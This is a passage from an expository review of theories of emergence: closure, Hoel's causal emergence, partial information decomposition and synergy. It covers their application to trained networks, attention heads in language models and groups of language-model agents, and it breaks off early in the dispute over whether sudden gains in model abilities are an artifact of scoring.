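*Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (Rosas, 2025) gives a general reason why closed levels exist. If exchanging certain micro states leaves all the transition probabilities unchanged, grouping those states produces a closed level. In the gas, for example, any two molecules can trade places. Rosas also trained Hopfield networks of 20 × 20 neurons on the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. Grouping by all these symmetries preserves only the identity of the letter, while grouping by rotations alone also preserves whether it is mirrored. These levels predicted their own state 250 steps later much better than random coarse-grainings with the same number of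 values. Symmetry is sufficient for closure but not necessary, so a network without obvious symmetries may still have closed levels.

### The lattice of levels

A system can have several closed levels at once. Rosas and colleagues consider a random walk, like the one through the city neighbourhoods, on a network of two communities with 10 nodes each and three with 20. The walker's community is a closed level. The size of that community is also a closed level, and a coarser one, because it doesn't distinguish between communities of equal size. They show that the closed levels of any system form a *lattice*, an ordering from fine to coarse in which any two levels have a nearest common coarser level and a nearest common finer level.

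Some entries in this lattice are trivial. Suppose one part of a system is pure noise, such as a fresh coin toss at every step. That part has information closure because neither the micro past nor the macro past helps predict it, yet its epsilon-machine has only one state. Rosas and colleagues therefore prefer to describe a system's architecture by a lattice of epsilon-machines, where all noise is a single entry and two copies of the same process count once.

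### What closure leaves open

Causal closure supports claims about interventions only if the micro description is complete. If the description omits a relevant variable, the causal states still capture predictive relationships, but conclusions drawn from them about the effects of interventions may be wrong. Researchers can obtain a complete description of an artificial network, but not of a brain when they record only a small sample of its neurons.

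Finding the closed levels is a harder problem. The number of ways to group a system's states grows faster than exponentially: 15 for four states, 115,975 for ten and about 52 trillion for twenty. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that estimating large epsilon-machines from data is the main practical obstacle. Their proofs also assume discrete states and statistics that don't change over time, but a transformer's activations are effectively continuous.

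Researchers also disagree about whether closure is the right thing to look for. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) objects that closure shows consistency between levels but not what the macro level contributes, and describes a macro level that is fully consistent with its micro level but adds no causal contribution of its own. Chris Adami, a complex-systems researcher, doubts in Quanta Magazine that a macro level can drive anything, since it is "just degrees of freedom that you've invented." Rosas and colleagues write that a causally closed process can be said to cause itself, but their theorems need only the weaker claim that micro details add nothing to prediction or control. An interventionist would probably accept that as enough for macro-level causation, though a follower of Kim would not.

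### Approximate closure

Exact closure is rare. If state 1 in the even version crossed with probability 0.21 instead of 0.2, the macro level would lose both information closure and causal closure, although the difference would be hard to notice. In living things, departures from closure can matter a great deal, and Rosas suggests in Quanta Magazine that organisms may even benefit from such "leaky" emergence.

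*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, the category-theoretic framework from November 2026, replaces the yes-or-no test with a *closure defect*. Carroll and Parola's test is whether coarse-graining before the system evolves gives the same result as coarse-graining afterward. The defect is the largest distance between the two results over a chosen set of micro states or distributions, and the level is approximately closed if the defect stays within a tolerance fixed in advance. *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence* (October 2026) uses essentially the same comparison.

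Suppose distance is the difference in crossing probability and the macro rule is 0.2. The slightly altered even version then has a defect of 0.01. Small defects can add up, but over ten steps the error in the predicted block probabilities is at most 0.1. The uneven version has a defect of 0.2 if the set includes every individual state, and zero if it includes only distributions spread evenly within each block. A reported defect therefore means little unless we know which micro states it covers.

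The framework treats closure as a check on accuracy and defines emergence separately. It represents each description as a *category*, which consists of objects and arrows between them that can be chained together, and each coarse-graining as a *functor*, a map between categories that preserves the chaining. A coarse-graining counts as emergence if it is of a permitted kind, does more than rename things, and improves some chosen attribute. The attribute need not involve time. In one example, coarse-graining a network of 450 nodes into a network of 9 communities raises a measure of clustering from 0.17 to 0.60. The same measure falls from 0.77 to zero in another network of the same size, whose communities form a ring.

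The attribute suggested for computational mechanics is predictive efficiency, the information a description carries about the future per bit of memory. In the even version, the four states take 2 bits to store and carry 0.278 bits about the future, so their efficiency is 0.139. The two blocks carry just as much but take only 1 bit to store, so the efficiency doubles. But the efficiency also rises in the uneven version, from 0.257 to 0.278, even though the blocks lose almost half of the predictive information and lack causal closure. So a coarse-graining can improve a sensible-looking score without giving the macro level its own rules.

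Researchers using the framework must choose the attribute and the permitted coarse-grainings themselves, with no general method for finding good ones. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* acknowledges that, unless they justify these choices independently, a finding of emergence may mean only that their preferred description did well on their preferred measure.

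## Can a coarse description have more causal power than a detailed one?

A closed macro level keeps everything that matters for its own future. Erik Hoel makes a bolder claim, that a macro level can have *more* causal power than the micro level it summarises. This theory is called *causal emergence*, and Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi first argued for it in 2013.

The argument that a coarse description can have more causal power than a detailed one starts from noise in the details. *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026) gives the example of a signal arriving at a neuron. Molecules jostle one another at random, so the signal doesn't determine exactly which ions will cross the membrane, but it may still reliably make the neuron fire.

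### Effective information

To measure this, suppose an experimenter sets a system to each of its states equally often and records the state that follows. *Effective information* is the mutual information between the set state and the next one. It doesn't depend on how often the system visits each state when left alone, which is why Hoel treats it as a measure of causation rather than correlation.

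*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) gives an example of a system with four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, the system moves to 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/3 each, and from state 4 it always stays in 4. If an experimenter sets the system to each state equally often, each state is also equally likely one step later, so the next state has an entropy of 2 bits. Knowing which state was set leaves log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits of uncertainty about the next state if it was 1, 2 or 3, and none if it was 4, for an average of 1.19 bits. The effective information is the difference, 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

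We can merge states 1, 2 and 3 into a macro state A and call state 4 B. Each state then always leads to itself. If the experimenter sets A and B equally often, the next state has an entropy of 1 bit, and knowing the present state removes all of that uncertainty. The effective information is therefore 1 bit, which is more than the detailed description had.

Two properties of the transition table account for the change. *Determinism* measures how reliably each state leads to a particular next state, and *degeneracy* measures how much the effects of different states overlap. For a system with n states:

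determinism = 1 − (average entropy of the next state, given the present one) / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − (entropy of the next state, with all present states set equally often) / log₂ n

effective information = log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy)

In the example, noise causes all the loss of causal power at the micro level. Overlap, where several states lead to the same next state, can cause an equal loss. Suppose instead that states 1, 2 and 3 always lead to state 1, and state 4 still leads to itself. There is no noise, but someone who sees state 1 can't tell which of the three states came before it.

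| | Noisy version | Overlapping version | Either version after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Determinism | 0.41 | 1 | 1 |
| Degeneracy | 0 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Determinism minus degeneracy | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1 |
| Effective information | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |

Causal emergence doesn't require randomness. Hoel gives a deterministic example, a network of six AND gates, which switch on only if both of their inputs are on. The network's effective information rises from 2.43 bits at the micro level to 3 bits at the best macro level.

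Merging states always lowers the ceiling, log₂ n, which falls from 2 bits to 1 in the four-state example. The macro level has more causal power only if determinism minus degeneracy rises by a larger factor than the ceiling falls. Here it rises by a factor of about 2.5, while the ceiling halves. Hoel compares this to an error-correcting code. A sender who uses the four states as four different signals can send twelve bits through the noisy system in six steps, but with many errors. If the sender uses only the distinction between A and B, the same twelve bits take twelve steps but arrive without errors.

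A coarse description cannot have more causal power than a micro description in which every state leads to its own unique successor, because determinism is then already 1 and degeneracy 0. This is a problem for some proposed examples of causal emergence. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents statistical mechanics as a typical case, but the classical laws for a closed box of molecules are deterministic and reversible, so the theory allows no gain there. Hoel answers that nobody yet knows whether fundamental physics is deterministic and reversible, and that nearly every model scientists use leaves something out and so contains noise or states with overlapping successors.

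### Scoring every scale

In *Now published*, an essay for general readers, Hoel concedes that the mathematics of the original theory had flaws. The theory relied on effective information, and it picked out a single scale, although brains and computers seem to work at several. It also reversed Kim's exclusion argument, so that the macro level could exclude the micro level, a result Hoel came to find hard to interpret.

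The second version, which Hoel set out in the 2025 preprint *Causal Emergence 2.0* and published in the journal *Patterns* in January 2026, starts from two simpler notions. A cause is *sufficient* to the extent that its effect follows it, and *necessary* to the extent that the effect would not have occurred without it. Determinism generalises sufficiency, and *specificity*, defined as 1 minus degeneracy, generalises necessity. The new score is determinism plus specificity minus 1. In the four-state example, it rises from 0.41 to 1 (fourth row of the table). The score equals effective information divided by log₂ n, where n is the number of states, so a description no longer scores higher just for having more states.

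The *Patterns* paper follows one path of successive mergers from the micro level upwards and records the gain at each step. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) score every possible way of grouping the states (4,140 for a system with eight states). They credit a scale only with its gain over the best score among all the finer scales that lead up to it.

The four-state example has 15 possible groupings, few enough to check by hand. Merging any two of the three wandering states raises the score from 0.41 to 0.58, so each of those three groupings is credited with 0.17. Merging all three raises the score to 1 and is credited with the remaining 0.42. Any grouping that merges state 4 with a wandering state scores below the micro level and gets no credit. The grouping with the most credit is the one most people would choose by eye. Still, it is a little odd to count a grouping that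 merges states 1 and 2 but keeps 3 separate as a causal level.

Most ways of grouping states are bad. Jansma and Hoel give a six-state system that scores 0.63 at the micro level. One grouping into three macro states lowers the score to 0.13 because it combines states that do different things. Another, which pairs the states suitably, raises it to 0.84. In a five-state system with a source, a two-state cycle and two end states, only five of the 52 possible groupings receive any credit, and the one that separates the source, cycle and end states receives the most.

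Jansma and Hoel call a system *top-heavy* if most of the credit goes to very coarse scales and *bottom-heavy* if it goes to scales close to the micro level. Hoel's measure of *emergent complexity* is the entropy of the gains along a path, which is high when many scales contribute. The *Patterns* paper compares two similar eight-state systems. The top-heavy one has an emergent complexity of 1.67 bits, and the one with real structure at intermediate scales has 2.56 bits. Jansma and Hoel also use loops of states to build systems in which exactly one macro scale gets credit. Merging states in a loop simplifies nothing until the whole loop becomes a single state, which always leads to itself.

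### Does the gain come from the system or from the experimenter?

Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee published a detailed critique of the first version in 2022. One of their objections is that nothing in a natural system singles out the rule of setting all states equally often. The four-state example shows why the rule matters, because following it makes the experimenter intervene differently at the two levels. Setting the four micro states equally often puts the system in the wandering group three-quarters of the time, while setting A and B equally often puts it there half the time.

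Suppose we match the interventions by setting states 1, 2 and 3 with probability 1/6 each and state 4 with probability 1/2. The next state then has an entropy of 1.79 bits, which falls to 0.79 bits once we know the present state. The detailed description therefore also carries exactly 1 bit, and the macro level no longer has an advantage. This is true of every system, because merging states can never increase mutual information when the underlying interventions are the same.

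Hoel's 2016 paper openly presents the change in interventions as the way a macro description gains causal power, just as a good code gets more information through a noisy telephone line. Eberhardt and Lee reply that a line's capacity is a guide to what a sender ought to do, and an actual sender may do something else. Hoel answers that nature's own interventions on a system may also follow regularities, some of which could match a macro description. That is possible, but it has to be shown case by case.

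Jansma and Hoel have a better defence of equal weights. To find out what a light switch does, we compare "up" with "down," and we don't weight them by the number of atomic arrangements that realise each. A randomised trial at the macro level treats the macro options equally, so they argue that a measure of macro causation should too. This seems right as an account of how people run experiments, but it is less convincing as a reason to say that the switch has causal power that its atoms lack.

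Hoel also argues that the result no longer depends on equal weights. In *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2022) examined more than a dozen measures from philosophy, statistics, psychology and genetics and found cases of causal emergence with all of them. They prove that the measures all rest on a small set of shared ingredients, which Hoel later used to build the second version. Because of this overlap, the agreement is weaker evidence than a dozen independent confirmations would be. The *Patterns* paper adds an example in which the macro level still gains when both levels weight states by how often the system visits them on its own.

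The other suspicion is that the gain is a product of normalisation. With the matched interventions above, both descriptions carry 1 bit, but the micro level's score is 1/2 and the macro level's is 1/1, so the whole gain comes from dividing by a smaller number. An eight-state system in the *Patterns* paper shows the same effect without any adjustment. Its states form two groups of four, and each state moves at random within its own group. Effective information is 1 bit before and after merging each group, but the normalised score triples from 0.33 to 1. Hoel counts this as causal emergence that the old measure failed to detect. A sceptic can say that the old measure was right, since both descriptions carry the same amount of information.

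Hoel's earlier work contains an argument for keeping the number of states in the measure. A two-position switch and a dial with 256 settings can both control a lamp perfectly, so both score 1 when the number of states is left out, but the dial has 8 bits of effective information and the switch has 1. In 2016 Hoel called this a crucial causal difference. The *Patterns* paper allows researchers to put the number of states back if they want a single scale that balances reliability against detail.

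The normalised score is best read as a measure of efficiency, the share of a description's distinctions that make a reliable difference to what happens next. Macro levels can be more efficient in this sense, which is useful to know when choosing which variables to manipulate. But calling this "more causal power" suggests a larger total, which the matched comparison rules out.

### Averaging over states that behave differently

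Eberhardt and Lee's other main objection applies even if we accept the measure. Total cholesterol is a poor causal variable because it combines two kinds of lipid with different effects on the heart, so the result of raising it depends on which kind goes up. Eberhardt and Lee call such an intervention *ambiguous*. Hoel's method removes the ambiguity by averaging equally over all the micro states in a macro state, as if raising cholesterol always meant raising both kinds by the same amount.

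A three-state system shows the problem. State a never leads to state c, state b leads to c one time in five, and c always stays put. When a or b doesn't lead to c, the next state is a or b with equal probability. The effective information is 0.73 bits for the full system and 0.76 bits after merging a and b, so the merged description scores higher under the first version of the theory. But the merged description gives a one in ten chance of reaching c, which is wrong for both a and b, so it lacks causal closure in the sense of the previous section.

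Eberhardt and Lee also show that the preferred macro level can depend on the time step. In one of their three-state systems, the best description of a single step, run twice, differs from the best description of two steps at once. One description keeps all three states and the other merges two of them. A researcher who records a network half as often might therefore find different "emergent" variables in it.

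Jansma and Hoel write that the second version resolves these mathematical criticisms, but their argument concerns only the equal weights. The *Patterns* paper discards macro levels that fail a check for consistency with the micro dynamics, which should exclude the worst cases. Jansma and Hoel drop that check, reporting that it made no significant difference to their results. The check can still matter in individual cases. For example, merging the uneven system from the previous section into two blocks raises its score, even though the blocks lack causal closure. Closure and causal emergence are separate tests, and a macro variable should probably pass both before anyone relies on it.

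### Attempts on trained networks

All of these calculations start from a complete and correct transition table, which Jansma and Hoel assume is available. The largest systems they analyse, using a shortcut instead of a full search, have 40 states, whereas a system of six neurons that are each either on or off has 64.

One way around this is to learn the coarse-graining from data. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information*, search recordings of a system's behaviour for the macro variables whose dynamics have the most effective information. Researchers have applied this approach to brain scans. Maximising effective information doesn't by itself favour closed macro levels, as *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* points out, so later methods also require the macro states to predict the micro states to a set accuracy. These studies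 usually use a neural network to find the macro variables of some other system.

Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, studied trained networks. They fed random activations into one layer, sorted the activations into bins, and measured how much information reached the next layer. For a single connection between two neurons with a common S-shaped activation function, effective information peaks at a weight of about 2.7 and then falls, because a very large weight pushes the receiving neuron to its limit whatever the input. The largest weights in a network therefore don't always have the most causal influence.

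They then measured the effective information of whole layers during training. It changed most while the network's errors were falling fastest, and stayed roughly flat once the network had begun to overfit. It changed very little in extra layers that the task didn't need. These results are suggestive, but they come from only three training runs per task on tiny networks. To keep the computation feasible, the team shrank images of handwritten digits to 5 × 5 pixels, used only the digits 0 to 4, and gave each hidden layer six neurons. Even so, each measurement took ten million random samples.

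The experiment also measured effective information only at the scale of individual neurons, and did not search for a macro level where it is higher. A network's forward pass normally contains no noise, so such a search would have to rely on overlap, which does exist because many inputs lead to the same output. The *Patterns* paper lists AI interpretability among the theory's possible uses but gives no example.

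## Can the whole carry information that no part carries?

Suppose someone posts an encrypted letter in one envelope and the key in another. The recipient can learn nothing about the message from either envelope alone, but can read all of it with both. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce *synergy*, information that several sources carry jointly but none carries alone. If the sender had put the same unencrypted message in both envelopes, the information would be *redundant*.

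Closure and effective information treat each state of a system as one item in a list, so they do not take into account how the system divides into parts. Another family of theories starts from the parts and defines a system as emergent when the whole carries predictive information that no single part carries.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

The simplest case of synergy is the *exclusive-or* of two fair coins, which is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Seeing only one coin gives 0 bits of information about the result, which is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, while seeing both reveals the result and so gives 1 bit.

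*Partial information decomposition*, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, splits the information that two sources carry about a target into four amounts. R is the redundant information, which either source provides. U₁ and U₂ are the *unique* information of each source, and S is the synergistic information. They have to add up to the ordinary mutual information:

first source alone = R + U₁

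second source alone = R + U₂

both sources together = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

| Sources and target | First alone | Second alone | Both | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent coins; the target is their exclusive-or | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit synergistic |
| Independent coins; the target copies the first | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit unique |
| Coins that always match; the target copies them | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit redundant |
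| Independent coins; the target is 1 only if both are 1 | 0.31 bits | 0.31 bits | 0.81 bits | Undetermined |

There are three equations for four unknowns. Requiring every amount to be non-negative leaves a single solution in the first three rows, but many in the last. In that row, the synergy is 0.19 bits if the coins share no information about the target, and 0.5 bits if they share the maximum possible, 0.31 bits. Getting a single number requires a definition of redundancy, and researchers disagree about which to use.

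### A test for emergence

In *Reconciling emergences*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) turned the decomposition into a theory of emergence by treating the present states of the parts as the sources and the future of the system as the target. They call a macro variable *causally emergent* if it carries information about the future that no single part carries. (Hoel uses the same name for a different property.) They prove that a system has such a variable exactly when its parts hold synergistic information about their joint future. The word "causal" is usually too strong, because with purely observational data it refers only to prediction.

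Their main example is *parity*, which is whether a row of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. Suppose that each step replaces the row with a random row of the same parity. The current parity then determines the next one, but even the complete row gives no information about any single future bit. Rosas and colleagues call this *causal decoupling*. If the parity instead determines the next value of one particular bit, they call it *downward causation*. This is a much weaker claim than strong emergence in Chalmers's sense, because anyone who knows all the bits can work out the parity without extra laws.

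Their practical test needs no definition of redundancy:

Ψ = I(macro now; macro later) − sum over the parts of I(part now; macro later)

A positive score shows emergence under any definition of redundancy that has a few basic properties. A score of zero or below is inconclusive. Researchers can use the test on systems with many parts because it compares only two variables at a time.

In one of the first applications, the team set two patterns in Conway's Game of Life on a collision course on a board of 225 cells. The macro variable was the types of pattern present, and the score was 0.58. The team also used recordings from 64 electrodes on the brain surface of a macaque that was reaching for objects. For these, the macro variable was the output of a decoder that estimated the position of the monkey's wrist from all the electrodes. The score was 1.275 over 8 milliseconds and stayed positive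 over intervals of up to about 0.2 seconds. The movement signal is therefore emergent relative to the electrodes, but each electrode picks up many neurons, so dividing the system into other parts could give a different result.

### Two systems with the same dynamics

Two systems of two bits show that the answer depends on the parts. In the *parity system*, each step picks a random pair of bits with the same parity as the current pair, so 00 and 11 lead to 00 or 11, and 01 and 10 lead to 01 or 10. In the *first-bit system*, the first bit never changes and a coin toss sets the second, so 00 and 01 lead to 00 or 01, and 10 and 11 lead to 10 or 11. The macro variable is the property that persists, which is parity in the first system and the value of the first bit in the second.

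| | Parity persists | First bit persists |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the next macro value from the present macro value | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The same, from the full state | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Closure of the macro level | All three kinds | All three kinds |
| Effective information, micro and macro | 1 bit and 1 bit | 1 bit and 1 bit |
| Hoel's normalised score, micro and macro | 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 and 1 |
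| Information about the next macro value from the first bit alone | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The same, from the second bit alone | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Synergy test (Ψ) | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Renaming state 11 as 01, 01 as 10, and 10 as 11, while leaving 00 unchanged, turns the parity system into the first-bit system. Any measure that uses only the transition table must therefore give both systems the same value. The synergy test distinguishes them because it also uses the identity of each bit. The first-bit system correctly scores zero, since its first bit alone carries all the information the present state provides about the future.

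Emergence as Rosas and colleagues define it always holds "with respect to a given microscopic partition," and researchers can partition a neural network in more than one way. Suppose neuron 1 carries a small signal plus a large fluctuation, and neuron 2 carries only the fluctuation. Either neuron alone reveals little about the signal, but subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 recovers it exactly, so the neurons are synergistic. If a researcher instead describes the same activations by "neuron 1 minus neuron 2" and "neuron 2," the first part alone contains the signal, so there is no longer any synergy. Interpretability researchers make this kind of change whenever they replace neurons with feature directions.

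The dependence on parts is useful for deciding which units to read or remove, but it is a drawback for deciding whether the network has a self-contained higher level, because that answer shouldn't change when we rename the states.

### The trouble with redundancy

The test subtracts shared information once for every part that has it, so it can miss synergy. Suppose three parts all carry the same bit, which persists. Each part also has a private bit, and only the parity of the three private bits persists. A macro variable made up of the shared bit and the parity carries 2 bits about its own future. Each part alone provides only the shared bit, so the score is 2 − 3 = −1, even though the parity is a bit of synergy.

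*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) adds the excess back. The first correction adds n − 1 times the information that all n parts share. In the example, this is 2 bits, which brings the score to the correct value of 1. Further corrections deal with information shared by smaller groups of parts. In a simulated flock of ten birds circling in tight formation, with the centre of the flock as the macro variable, the first correction raised the score from −1.39 to 0.66. For schools of ten real fish, the score rose from −0.01 to 0.98.

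The corrections can also change which system looks most emergent. A loosely coordinated flock scored highest on the original test, but with every correction applied, the rigid flock scored higher.

Another drawback of the corrected test is that it needs a definition of redundancy. Sas and colleagues use the *minimum mutual information*, the smallest amount of information that any of the sources carries about the target. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) points out that this is only an upper bound on redundancy. For example, if two unrelated bits both persist and the macro variable is the pair, the original test gives 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. But each bit carries 1 bit about the pair, so the minimum is 1 and the corrected score is 1, which counts as emergence even though the bits are unrelated.

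Williams and Beer's original measure has the same problem. When the sources are two independent bits and the target is the pair, it assigns them 1 bit of redundancy, in effect treating equal amounts of information as the same information. Researchers have since proposed many replacements. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on which is best.

Part of the disagreement cannot be resolved. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, prove that three familiar properties of information cannot all hold for the decomposition. These are that no amount is negative, that relabelling changes nothing, and that information follows a *chain rule*, by which information about a pair equals information about one member plus information about the other once the first is known.

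Two independent coins are enough to show the conflict. Let the target be the first coin together with the exclusive-or of both. If we start with the first coin, the second coin gives no information about it, so the coins share 0 bits. Once we know the first coin, it gives no further information about the exclusive-or, so they again share 0 bits, for a total of 0. If we start with the exclusive-or instead, neither coin alone gives any information about it, so they share 0 bits. But once we know the exclusive-or, each coin reveals the rest of the target, so they share 1 bit, and the total is 1 even though the coins and the target are the same.

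*Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (Gutknecht, 2026) proves that a similar conflict arises with three or more sources. Suppose one source carries no information about the target but determines which of two other sources copies the target and which is constant. Once we know the first source, a chain rule for sources implies that the other two share no information about the target, but a ban on negative amounts of information implies that they share some. Some researchers drop the ban and interpret negative amounts as misinformation.

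The number of amounts also grows very quickly with the number of sources. Three sources have 18 amounts but only seven equations to determine them, and six sources have nearly eight million amounts. Most studies of large systems therefore look at two parts at a time.

### A synergistic core in language models

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) measured synergy between attention heads, which work in parallel within each attention step of a transformer. For one model, DeepSeek V2 Lite, they measured it between *experts*, sub-networks that are each active for only some tokens. The models wrote 100-token replies to prompts that ranged from correcting a sentence to writing a dialogue in which one character comforts another. For every token, the researchers recorded the *norm*, or length, of each head's output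 vector, which gave 100 numbers per head for each reply.

They then analysed the heads in pairs with *integrated information decomposition*, which extends the method to change over time. It classifies information by how two parts carry it now and how they carry it at the next step, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. They measured synergy as the information that is synergistic at both steps, and redundancy as the information that is redundant at both. They averaged each measure over all the pairs that included a given head, ranked the heads on each measure, and subtracted one rank from the other.

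In all the model families tested, the middle layers were the most synergistic and the early and late layers were the most redundant. Public snapshots of Pythia-1B from different stages of training show that this pattern was absent at the start and formed gradually, so it depends on learning and not on the transformer design alone. Because the method uses ranks, it shows where synergy is relatively high but not how much there is.

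The team modelled its analysis on work by Andrea Luppi and colleagues on the human brain. In the cortex, redundancy dominates in the areas that handle sensory input and movement. Synergy is concentrated in the default mode and executive control networks, which are associated with complex thought. Humans also have more synergy than other primates, but about the same redundancy. The connection patterns match too. In both brains and language models, synergistic links form a network with short paths between any two units, while redundant links form separate clusters. The parallel is striking, but it may reflect something common to many systems with an input end and an output end.

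To test whether the synergistic heads matter, the team added noise to the top 25% of them. Accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, fell more than when they added noise to random heads. Noise in the most redundant heads reduced accuracy the least.

They then trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, updating only half of its heads. With reinforcement learning, updating the synergistic half gave better results than updating a random half (Hedges' g of about 1.4) or the redundant half (about 5.0). *Hedges' g* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs. With supervised training on worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference. The team's explanation is that reinforcement learning favours general methods, which need synergy, while supervised training favours memorisation, which can happen in any head.

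A g of 5.0 means that the results of the two conditions hardly overlapped. It does not show that the gain in accuracy was large, and each condition had only five runs. The two kinds of training also used different data. A more serious problem is that the synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, but they were compared with random or redundant heads instead of less synergistic heads from the same layers. Depth could therefore explain the results as well as synergy. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026), which scores heads by a different method, found the most influential heads of the 22-layer model TinyLlama in layers 8 to 16, which fits both explanations.

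However, some earlier studies found that middle layers can be removed with little loss of performance. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reply that those studies may have used tasks that require little integration of information. This explanation is plausible but needs a direct test.

The measurements are also crude. The vectors [3, 4] and [5, 0] both have norm 5, so a head can send different information to later layers without changing the recorded number. The team acknowledges this and notes that the analysis leaves out the MLP blocks. Analysing pairs also misses any synergy that needs three or more heads. For example, knowing two of three bits gives no information about the parity of all three.

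It is also unclear which redundancy measure the study used. The paper's methods section names Williams and Beer's original measure, while Riedl and Rosas write that the study used the minimum mutual information. Both measures overstate the synergy of unrelated bits that merely persist, so two heads whose norms each follow their own steady pattern might look synergistic without interacting. Despite these problems, the approach is spreading, and *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same pairwise scores to choose which heads to remove.

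A more direct method is to remove heads in combination and measure the effect on performance. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) tests all 1,024 combinations of ten GPT-2 heads that help the language model complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Three heads that had almost no effect individually contributed substantially in pairs, so researchers who test one component at a time would probably miss them. This is synergy in performance rather than in bits of information, but the evidence is causal. The method doesn't scale easily, since 20 heads would have over a million combinations.

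### Groups of agents

The parts can also be whole models. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play a guessing game. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents didn't know the group's size or each other's guesses, and the only feedback was "too high" or "too low." If every agent reacts the same way, the sum swings back and forth past the target, so the agents need to behave differently from one another.

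Each of the three conditions had 200 groups. In one, agents received only the rules of the game. In another, each agent was given a persona, and in the last, agents had personas and were told to "think about what other agents might do." Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions.

Riedl used the group's error as the macro variable and found that about 3.5% of groups individually passed the synergy test at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce. But a joint test across all the groups was highly significant, and the typical score, after correction for bias, was above zero in every condition. The evidence for synergy therefore comes from pooling the groups.

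A separate test measured how much synergistic information pairs of agents carried about their joint next guesses, and again gave positive results. It used Williams and Beer's measure, so even two agents that ignored each other and stuck to their own habits could score above zero. Riedl guards against this by comparing the results with shuffled data, including a shuffle that preserves each agent's habits but breaks the alignment between agents.

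The instruction to think about others did change how the groups behaved. The guesses of three agents together predicted the group's later error better than chance only in that condition. But they predicted it no better than the guesses of the best two of those agents, so there was no sign of synergy beyond pairs. Neither synergy nor redundancy on its own predicted success, though groups with both did better. Riedl's interpretation that groups need shared goals as well as complementary roles is reasonable, but it is based on a single game.

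### Should claims of emergence rest on synergy?

In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas argued that AI researchers use "emergence" and "synergy" so loosely that nobody can compare or properly dispute their claims. They propose that a system's behaviour counts as emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. The same criterion would apply to attention heads, groups of agents, and people working with AI.

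As an example of the last, they cite an experiment in which people answered questions alone and with an AI's help. People improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, which is hard to explain by copying. The AI may only have reminded people of things they already knew. Riedl and Rosas count that as synergy too, because the knowledge affected the answer only when person and AI worked together. This follows from their definition, but it makes the category very broad.

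They also concede that the theory doesn't specify the parts, the target, the timescale or the redundancy measure, so researchers have to justify their choices and check whether the results hold under others. They still consider the vocabulary useful when the full calculation is impossible, because simpler measures often mix synergy with redundancy.

Making researchers state these choices would be a clear improvement, but synergy is too narrow to require for every claim of emergence. A chess-playing network with one neuron for each fact about the board could have an excellent world model whose variables follow their own rules, yet have no synergy between neurons about any of those facts. If the network instead scrambled each fact across several neurons, as in the two envelopes, the synergy would be high but the world model would be no better. Synergy measures how a network spreads information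 over the parts someone has chosen, not whether its higher level is self-contained.

Riedl and Rosas also make predictions that could show whether the measure is useful in practice. One is that language models will fail most often on questions that require them to combine separate clues. Their example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there to be washed. To test this prediction, researchers would need to measure the synergy in a set of questions before finding out which ones the models get wrong.

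## Are sudden gains in ability a sign of emergence?

None of the theories discussed so far requires emergence to be sudden. In research on language models, though, "emergence" often means a sudden gain in ability.

That use became popular when Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of examples. The best-known is the rise in accuracy on three-digit addition from 1% to 80%, which *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) reports for GPT-3, a family of models from 2020. Another is Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model performed at chance, and its developers suspected that the design was the cause. A later model, PaLM, beat chance at 540 billion parameters without a major change in design. The loss, a measure of average error in predicting the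 next token, fell smoothly as models grew, so researchers could forecast it but not these abilities.

### The metric dispute

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jump usually comes from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten digits, the model gets each one right with the same probability, and only a perfect answer counts. The chance of a perfect answer is then that probability multiplied by itself ten times:

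| Chance that each digit is right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
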